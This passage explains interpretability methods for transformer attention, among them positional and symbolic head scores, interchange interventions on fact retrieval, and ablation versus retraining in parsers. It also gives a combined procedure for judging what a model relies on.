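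Real heads rarely meet either definition exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues measure how close they come. They divide the text into blocks and swap two of them. Let $d_i$ and $d_j$ be the average attention weights on the two locations before the swap, and $d_i'$ and $d_j'$ the weights on the same locations afterwards. The scores are

$$s_{\text{POS}} = \sum_\pi \alpha(\pi)\cos\big((d_i', d_j'), (d_i, d_j)\big), \qquad s_{\text{SYM}} = \sum_\pi \alpha(\pi)\cos\big((d_i', d_j'), (d_j, d_i)\big)$$

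where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity and $\pi$ runs over the swaps. The weights $\alpha(\pi)$ add up to one and are larger for swaps between blocks that received very different amounts of attention. Here are some made-up heads, with a single swap each:

| Head | Weights before | Weights after | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
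| Symbolic | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Equal mixture | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Uniform | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mixed head and the uniform head both get two fairly high scores, although the mixed head is very selective on the original text. A researcher who finds two high scores should therefore check the attention weights before concluding that the attention is uniform.

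Urrutia and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, on lists of 256 names and favourite colours followed by a question about one person. Attention heads were mostly positional in the early layers and mostly symbolic in the late layers. Heads also behaved more symbolically when the question concerned the first person in the list, and more positionally as the answer moved towards the end.

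The scores also show how heads use rotary encodings. A rotary score is a sum over pairs of coordinates, each with its own frequency $\theta_t$:

$$s_n(x_j,\, j) = \sum_t \left\langle K_t x_j,\; R_{\theta_t}^{\,n-j}\, Q_t x_n \right\rangle$$

where $Q_t$ and $K_t$ produce the $t$-th pair of coordinates in the query and key. Each term can get its own positional and symbolic score. Low frequencies were mostly symbolic and moderately high ones mostly positional, and at the highest frequencies some heads scored high on both. The arithmetic makes this unsurprising. A pair that rotates by 0.001 radians per token has turned only 0.1 radians after 100 tokens, and the cosine of 0.1 is 0.995, so distance hardly affects the score. A pair that rotates by 0.1 radians per token has turned more than one and a half times.

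To test whether the frequency affects performance, Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer models that each had a single frequency. Models with a low frequency did poorly at returning the token at a given position, and models with a high frequency did poorly at finding a token by its content.

A head's behaviour doesn't show what the whole network does. Urrutia and colleagues construct a one-layer network whose head is purely positional, but the network still solves a small retrieval task by content because its MLP does the matching.

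The label also depends on what stays fixed during the swap. The definition holds the receiving token's vector fixed, but if a researcher swaps blocks in the prompt itself, every layer recomputes its vectors. Suppose the question is about Ann, the early layers compute that she is second in the list, and a later head attends to the second entry. If Ann moves to fifth place, the early layers will compute "fifth" instead, and the head will attend to the fifth entry. The head gets a high symbolic score because its attention followed Ann, even though it selected her entry by position.

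### How these heads form in training

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, used the same scores to follow heads through training. They trained 12-layer decoders, with one head per layer and rotary encodings, on two tasks with the same structure. In the number task, the model reads a number, goes back that many tokens, and repeats this step until it reaches a letter. In the letter task, each token is a pair, and the model goes next to the pair whose first letter matches the current pair's second letter. Both tasks used sequences of 17 tokens and up to four steps.

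At the start of training, both scores were high for every head, because random weights give nearly uniform attention. Accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The letter task produced only symbolic heads. In the number task, positional heads counted back, and symbolic heads in later layers kept the answer in place until the output. The study proves that either kind of head could keep the answer in place, so we couldn't have predicted from the task alone which kind training would produce for this.

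The two solutions carried over to longer inputs very differently. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to a length of 850, about 50 times the training length, while the number task barely worked beyond the training length. To explain this, the study builds a simple head for each task and calculates its discrepancy, the largest gap it can have between its highest and second-highest scores at length $n$. For the positional head, with frequency $\theta$, the gap is at most

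$$\min\left(1 - \cos\theta,\; \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right)$$

because as a sequence gets longer, some pair of positions must end up at nearly the same angle. For the symbolic head, which has to tell eight letters apart, it is at most $1 - \cos(2\pi/8 - n\theta)$. With frequencies taken from the trained models, the positional bound falls from 0.07 at 17 tokens to 0.002 at 100, and the symbolic one only from 0.26 to 0.13.

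GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed the same contrast on one-step versions of the tasks when they answered without reasoning first. At a length of 100, all three scored below 10% on the number task and above 65% on the letter task. This fits the theory, but nobody measured these models' attention heads, and counting back many tokens may be hard for other reasons. A sharp drop in scores on longer inputs is therefore a reason to suspect that a model relies on position, but weaker evidence than a direct test.

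### Copying an internal state from one run to another

Conflict inputs test which signal determines the output, but a suitable input doesn't always exist. In the example with Ann, "the second entry" and "Ann's entry" refer to the same entry in any prompt where she is second, so rewording the prompt can't separate them. Researchers can instead use an interchange intervention, in which they run the model on two prompts, copy an internal vector from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes.

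Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used this method to study how language models retrieve facts from a list. Their original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer shows what information the vector was carrying:

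| Mechanism | What the copied vector specifies | Answer in the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second entry in the list | jam |
| Lexical | The entry that contains "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | pie |
| None of these | Nothing that affects the retrieval | tea |

The causal mask makes the reflexive mechanism necessary for some questions. Suppose the text is "Tim loves tea" and the question is who loves tea. The lexical mechanism would need the vector for "Tim" to contain "tea", which is impossible because "tea" comes later in the text. But the vector for "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can retrieve when it processes the question.

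An answer of "pie" could also mean that the copied vector already contained the answer. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the same layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So at the earlier layer, the vector held a pointer to a word that the original prompt did not contain.

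They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and tested two of the models on all ten tasks. With 20 entries in the list, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last entry. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma-2-2B. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence there, and which mattered more depended on the answer's position within its entry. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer came first, the lexical mechanism dominated when it came last, and both contributed when it was in between.

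The 20% probably understates the influence of position. Many of the remaining answers matched no mechanism exactly but came from entries close to the one the positional mechanism pointed to, so the positional signal was present but less precise. Urrutia and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their one-layer models, where accuracy fell most in the middle of the sequence when the rotary frequency was too low for a positional task. An entry at the end has close competitors on only one side, which may help explain why an imprecise positional signal still works there.

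To measure the mixture, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula for the logit of each entry $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the entries that the three mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list, while the other two terms each favour a single entry. They fitted it to 70% of 8,000 average answer distributions, covering every combination of the three pointers, and kept the rest for validation and testing. This table gives the similarity between the formula's predictions and Gemma-2-2B's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a task with three items per entry:

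| Version of the formula | Answer is first item | Answer is middle item | Answer is last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional term only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional, exact entry only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
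| All entries equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

A purely positional account limited to one exact entry fits worse than assuming all entries are equally likely. Allowing for imprecision greatly improves its fit, but the best fit still requires all three mechanisms.

The mixture also changes with the number of entries and the text between them. As the list grows from 3 to 20 entries, the positional mechanism loses influence in the middle of the list. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the entries, up to about 10,000 tokens in all, the lexical mechanism weakened. The positional mechanism gained slightly but became less precise for early entries.

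"Position" here means an entry's place in the list, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model works it out from rotary encodings, the causal mask or something else. The intervention makes the mechanisms conflict, whereas in ordinary text they agree and the model nearly always answers correctly. The percentages therefore describe which mechanism prevails when they conflict, and may not reflect how much each contributes in ordinary text.

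### Why a mixture defeats a yes-or-no question

Gemma-2-2B clearly relies on position to retrieve facts from the first and last entries in a list of 20. In the middle, position narrows the choice to a few neighbouring entries, and other signals help select one of them. How much the model appears to rely on position overall therefore depends on which entries the researcher asks about. Earlier studies that used only two or three entries found that the positional mechanism could explain the models' behaviour, which seems to be right for lists that short.

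A test for content can go wrong in the same way. Dropping the lexical term from the fitted formula hardly matters when the answer is the first item in its entry, but matters a lot when it is the last. A researcher who tried only the first kind of question might conclude that the model doesn't use the lexical mechanism. It's more useful to report how strongly each signal affects the answer under stated conditions, such as the list's length and the answer's place in it.

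This also limits what a position-only model could show. If one succeeded on lists of three entries, it would probably be correct to infer that the ordinary model also retrieves by position. For a position-only model that succeeded on lists of 20, the same inference would be right near the ends of the list but wrong in the middle, and the model's accuracy would not show where the inference stopped being right.

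## Reading retraining and test-time ablation together

Retraining and ablation test different things, so a study that does both can show more than either would alone. Kitaev and Klein's 2018 parser study did both, and its further experiments help explain the gap between its two main results.

### What the parser experiments show

The parser reads a sentence with an eight-layer transformer that has no causal mask. It scores every possible phrase from the vectors at the phrase's two ends, then finds the tree with the highest total score. Training it with position-only attention lowered its F1 by only 0.27 points. Kitaev and Klein had expected the restricted parser to do fairly well, because eight heads with fixed targets can imitate a convolution, which combines each word with a fixed set of neighbours. Still, they thought it strange that content attention helped so little.

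They concluded that the parser "predominantly makes use of position-based attention". For the ordinary version, this conclusion rests on the retraining result, which shows only that position is nearly sufficient. The evidence is better for the version with separate halves, which they call factored. Ablating its content attention lowered its F1 from 93.15 to 90.84, and ablating its position attention lowered it to 72.45, so it relied on both signals but more on position.

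We can't compare the 0.27 directly with the factored parser's loss of 2.31, because Kitaev and Klein didn't retrain the factored parser with position-only attention. They also didn't train a content-only version of either parser. We can't use the 72.45 as a content-only score, because the rest of that network was trained with position attention.

They also never removed both signals at once. Doing so would make attention uniform, but the parser would still have each word, its position and its part of speech (supplied by a separate program). If that version scored 70, content attention would account for only about 2 of the 72 points that remain without position.

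Content attention mattered more in the later layers. Removing it from the first four layers caused a loss of 0.33 points, and removing it from the last four caused a loss of 1.38. Removing it from all eight caused a loss of 2.31, more than the 1.71 total of the separate losses, so each half of the network may partly make up for the other. The positional and content signals are also not fully separate. The two halves of each vector share one set of attention weights, so after the first layer the positional half is an average whose weights depend partly on content. Removing content from the scores therefore changes the positional half too.

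### The same restriction after training and during it

A cleaner comparison uses the factored parser throughout. Kitaev and Klein let tokens attend to each other only within a set distance, or window. They applied the window to the trained parser and also trained new parsers with it. A strict window applies to every token, while a relaxed one exempts the first two and last two tokens of the sentence, which include the start and end markers.

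| Window | Strict, test time only | Relaxed, test time only | Strict, training and test | Relaxed, training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.65 | 89.82 | 92.74 | 92.94 |
| 10 | 89.83 | 92.20 | 92.92 | 93.00 |
| 20 | 92.48 | 92.91 | 93.06 | 93.17 |
| None | 93.15 | 93.15 | 93.15 | 93.15 |

A strict window of 10 lowers performance by 3.32 points when applied at test time but by only 0.23 after retraining, about a fourteenth as much. For a window of 5, the drops are 11.50 and 0.41 points.

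The same connections are available in both cases, so the difference must come from the weights. With a window of 10, information can still travel about 80 positions, moving up to 10 in each of the eight layers. A parser trained with the window can learn to relay information this way. The original parser learned to use direct links between distant words, and nothing in its training taught it to relay information through the words in between.

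Blocking a link can also send the wrong information to later layers. Suppose a head gives a distant word a score of 5 and ten nearby words a score of 0 each. The distant word gets 94% of the weight and each nearby word gets 0.6%. If the window works like a causal mask, removing the distant word raises each nearby word to 10%, about 16 times its usual weight, so the head passes on a mix of nearby words that later layers don't usually receive.

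Much of the test-time loss occurs because a strict window cuts some heads off from the start marker. Kitaev and Klein noticed that these heads almost always attend to it, perhaps to gather information about the whole sentence or because they detect nothing relevant. Exempting the four end tokens from the window recovers 71% of the loss at window sizes of both 5 and 10. During retraining, such heads can learn to use a different token.

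Kitaev and Klein conclude that long-distance attention is still essential for the best accuracy. However, the parsers retrained with a window lost little F1, and the one with a relaxed window of 20 did very slightly better than the one with no window. They don't report how much F1 varies between training runs, so we can't tell whether differences of this size are real. The comparison does show that the original parser relied heavily on long-distance attention, even though the task barely requires it.

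A window restricts how far attention can reach, so we can't apply the factor of 14 to the content ablation. But the window result shows that a loss of 2.31 after ablation is compatible with a very small loss after retraining, even in the same architecture.

### When an ablation removes more than intended

As the heads that use the start marker show, an ablation can cut a path the researcher didn't mean to test. In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) measured this effect in convolutional networks that label every position in a sequence. Some blocks of layers let these networks combine information from distant positions. Tian removed the blocks from trained networks, then trained new networks without them, and compared the losses in accuracy.

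The result depended on the normalization layers, which rescale the network's vectors using their mean and spread. When each position had its own statistics, performance was 0.437 worse after ablation and 0.374 worse after retraining without the block. When the statistics covered the whole sequence, it was 0.410 worse after ablation but only 0.045 worse after retraining. Whole-sequence statistics give every position a summary of the sequence. Removing a block also removed its normalization layers and so part of that summary, but a retrained network could get that part from its remaining normalization layers.

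Across several levels of difficulty, the ablation loss was 8.3 times the retraining loss in simulated genetic data and 16.1 times in real genetic data. Without the extra path, the ratio was only 1.1 to 1.3. So adaptation during training doesn't always make a large difference, and a very large gap between the two losses is a reason to check what else the ablation removed.

Tian says the larger figure overstates what the blocks contribute. That is right for someone deciding whether to build a network with them. But a narrower ablation, such as one that changes only the queries and keys, is the better remedy when the question is what the trained network relies on.

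### Whether the ordinary parser used content well

The small drop in performance with position-only attention may have another explanation. Separating content from position raised the parser's F1 from 92.67 to 93.15, so the ordinary parser may have been using content poorly. If so, removing content would have done little harm.

Kitaev and Klein checked whether a simpler change could explain the gain, but only full separation raised the score. Putting content and position side by side in each vector, without separating the matrices that process them, gave 92.60. Splitting the matrices in the same way but adding content and position together at the input gave 92.63. The second control matters because splitting the matrices removes about half of the parameters, which might have helped by itself.

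The position-only parser scores 0.75 points below the factored parser, nearly three times the original gap of 0.27. A factored design might have helped the position-only parser too, so the larger gap isn't a clean estimate of how much content contributes. Still, the change in the gap shows that the apparent value of a signal depends on how well the reference model uses it.

Rotary models can have the same weakness. In a rotary score, the content of two tokens affects the distance at which the score peaks. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues removed this interaction, so that content sets only the strength of each term and position sets its angle. They tested both designs on a task in which the model must find a given letter in a string and then name the letter a certain number of places away. The rotary model reached 11% accuracy and the new design reached 95%. Matching the rotary model would take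 a restricted model only 11% accuracy, which would show very little about what the task requires.

On ordinary text the gain was much smaller, with perplexity falling from 21.55 to 21.33 at 124 million parameters and from 15.85 to 15.45 at 774 million. The new design uses a smooth function to keep the strengths positive. A variant that uses ReLU instead separates the signals just as fully, but its perplexity at 124 million parameters was 21.55, the same as the rotary model's, so separation can't be the whole reason for the gain.

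### Four joint outcomes

Suppose a researcher trains a position-only model and also removes position from the attention scores of a trained ordinary model. There are four possible outcomes. (The same table works for content if one swaps the two signals.)

| Position-only model | Removing position from the ordinary model | Reading | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Hurts | Position is sufficient, and the ordinary model relies on it | The ablation damaged something other than the use of position |
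| Succeeds | Does little harm | Position is sufficient, but the ordinary model relies on content | The ordinary model uses both signals, and either can cover for the other |
| Fails | Hurts | The ordinary model relies on position together with content | Position is sufficient, but the restricted model was too small or trained badly |
| Fails | Does little harm | Position is not sufficient, and the ordinary model doesn't rely on it | The ordinary model needs position for a few inputs, and the average hides this |

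If we ignore the change of architecture, the parser belongs in the top row. A model in that row may also rely on content, and the parser lost 2.31 points without it.

The ordinary model may still use position even when the restricted model succeeds and the ablation does little harm. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) shows why, using fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one setting, fine-tuning raised the score from 0.136 to 0.985. Undoing the changes to the attention layers' value and output matrices reduced accuracy only slightly. Yet applying only those changes to the original model gave 0.822, or 81% of the gain. A component can therefore produce most of a gain by itself even when removing it does little harm. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that self-repair can produce the same pattern.

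If the restricted model fails and the ablation hurts performance, position and content may work together, as they must in the letter-finding task. A researcher should still try a deeper restricted model before accepting this explanation.

### A combined procedure

No single experiment can rule out all of these rival explanations, but a series of experiments can rule out most of them. The first step is to train unrestricted, position-only, content-only and uniform-attention models with the same depth, equally careful tuning and several random seeds each. If the content-only model has a causal mask, the researcher also has to check whether the model is getting information about token order from the mask.

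The uniform-attention model's scores depend on neither position nor content. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, proposed this baseline for LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. They trained classifiers with equal attention on every word and compared them with ordinary ones. On two sets of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets from their later experiments, reasoning that attention can't explain much about a model that doesn't need it. In identifying diabetes from hospital records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention contributed more to that task.

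The baseline makes it possible to express a restricted model's score as a share of what selective attention adds:

$$\text{share} = \frac{R - U}{O - U}$$

where $R$, $U$ and $O$ are the scores of the restricted, uniform and ordinary models. There is no uniform version of the parser, but the share would depend heavily on one. If it scored 80, position-only attention would recover 98% of the benefit. If it scored 92, the figure would be 60%.

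If a model with uniform attention succeeds at a task, the task doesn't need position or content scores. *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026) tests this with uniform weights in both training and evaluation. Across six comparisons, average performance changed by at most 0.36 points, and every confidence interval included zero. At the standard setting, though, no attention weight can be more than 2.7 times another in the same row, so the learned attention could never be very selective. The study also tried sharper attention, which didn't consistently help.

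Several seeds are necessary because small gaps may be chance. Suppose F1 varies between runs of the same parser with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.28, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.27. With five runs of each parser, the standard error of the difference in means falls to 0.13, about half the same gap. Attention can also vary between runs when accuracy doesn't. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of each classifier and found that attention patterns for patients without diabetes differed considerably between copies.

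They also trained classifiers to reproduce an ordinary model's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, one of these classifiers reached an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the ordinary model. The average difference between the two models' attention patterns was 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69. We therefore can't infer an ordinary model's attention from another model that matches its accuracy, or even its predictions, so the remaining steps have to examine the ordinary model itself.

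The next step is to remove position, content and then both from the ordinary model's scores, in every seed. Removing both shows whether either signal can compensate for the loss of the other, and how much performance there is to lose, which is the figure missing from the parser study. Repeating this across seeds shows whether the reliance is typical or specific to one run. It also helps to make attention uniform in the trained position-only model. That model's scores depend entirely on position, so the resulting drop in performance shows roughly how much damage to expect when reliance is complete.

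Conflict inputs then help rule out that an ablation hurt performance only because it put the network in an unfamiliar state. For the parser, one could insert a phrase between a verb and its object. A head that finds the object by distance will attend to a word in the inserted phrase, while a head that finds it by content will still attend to the object. General damage would rarely produce exactly the answer that one solution predicts. Where no suitable conflict exists, as with the adjacent pairs discussed earlier, a researcher has to intervene on internal vectors instead.

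After the ablation, a researcher can fine-tune the model briefly without the signal and record how quickly its performance returns. Gelberg and colleagues removed the rotary encodings from a language model with 360 million parameters that had trained on 600 billion tokens. The model regained over 95% of its performance on standard benchmarks after training on less than 5 billion more tokens, or 0.8% of the original training. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes the same procedure on a model with 120 billion parameters. The loss rose by about 0.12, a 13% increase in perplexity, and recovered quickly.

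Fast recovery shows that a good solution without the signal lies close to the ordinary model's weights. This can correct a misleading failure in the first step. In the smaller experiment by Gelberg and colleagues described earlier, perplexity was 23.77 after training without encodings from the start, 21.73 after removing them late and 21.72 after keeping them. (The causal mask still supplied order, so the result doesn't show that content was sufficient.)

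But a model can also recover quickly after losing a signal it was using. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) deleted the neurons most important for recognising names from DistilBERT, a small language model. Performance dropped sharply, but after two passes through the training data, F1 was within 0.022 of its original value. The network had used those neurons and then learned to replace them. Retraining only the rescaling layers at first can help narrow down the cause of the drop. If that restores performance, the ablation probably disturbed the scale of the vectors more than it removed necessary information.

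The last step is to start an unrestricted model from a restricted solution, continue training and check whether the model keeps that solution. This tests whether the solution is stable in the ordinary architecture, as both solutions were in the histogram task. If the model quickly moves away from the restricted solution and its loss falls, ordinary training is unlikely to produce that solution.

If it stays, the reason may be how the scores combine. In *ConViT* (2021), d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues started image classifiers with strongly positional attention that imitated a convolution. With ordinary summed scores, this helped early in training but hurt later, because the attention kept ignoring content. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) calls such attention greedy, meaning it starts using whichever signal is easier at the time and then keeps using it.

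This happens because the softmax is applied to the sum of the positional and content scores. Suppose there are ten tokens, position gives one of them a lead of 8, and content gives another a lead of 1. The token that content favours gets only 0.0009 of the weight, so changes to the content scores hardly affect the output, and the gradients that would improve them are small. d'Ascoli and colleagues instead applied the softmax to each signal separately and mixed the results with a learned gate, which initially gave position 73% of the weight. With that initial gate, the same token would get 0.06. A researcher can test whether a model is merely stuck by weakening the initial positional scores and comparing the final loss with that of models trained from random weights. Even if the loss is equally low, random starts may usually lead to a different solution.

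### Wording the claim

If a position-only model succeeds and nobody has tested the ordinary one, the claim should stop at sufficiency. Ablations and conflict inputs can add a claim about the particular models tested, and repeating them across seeds can extend it to what the training procedure typically produces. The parser study supports something like this:

A parser trained with position-only attention scores reached 92.40 F1 on the development set, against 92.67 for an unrestricted parser of the same depth. Position in the attention scores is therefore nearly sufficient for this task, although the values still carried content and we don't know how much F1 varies between runs. In a separate version that keeps content and position apart, removing position from the attention scores after training lowered F1 by 20.70 and removing content lowered it by 2.31, so that model relied on both signals.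 We have not tested which signals the original unrestricted parser relied on.
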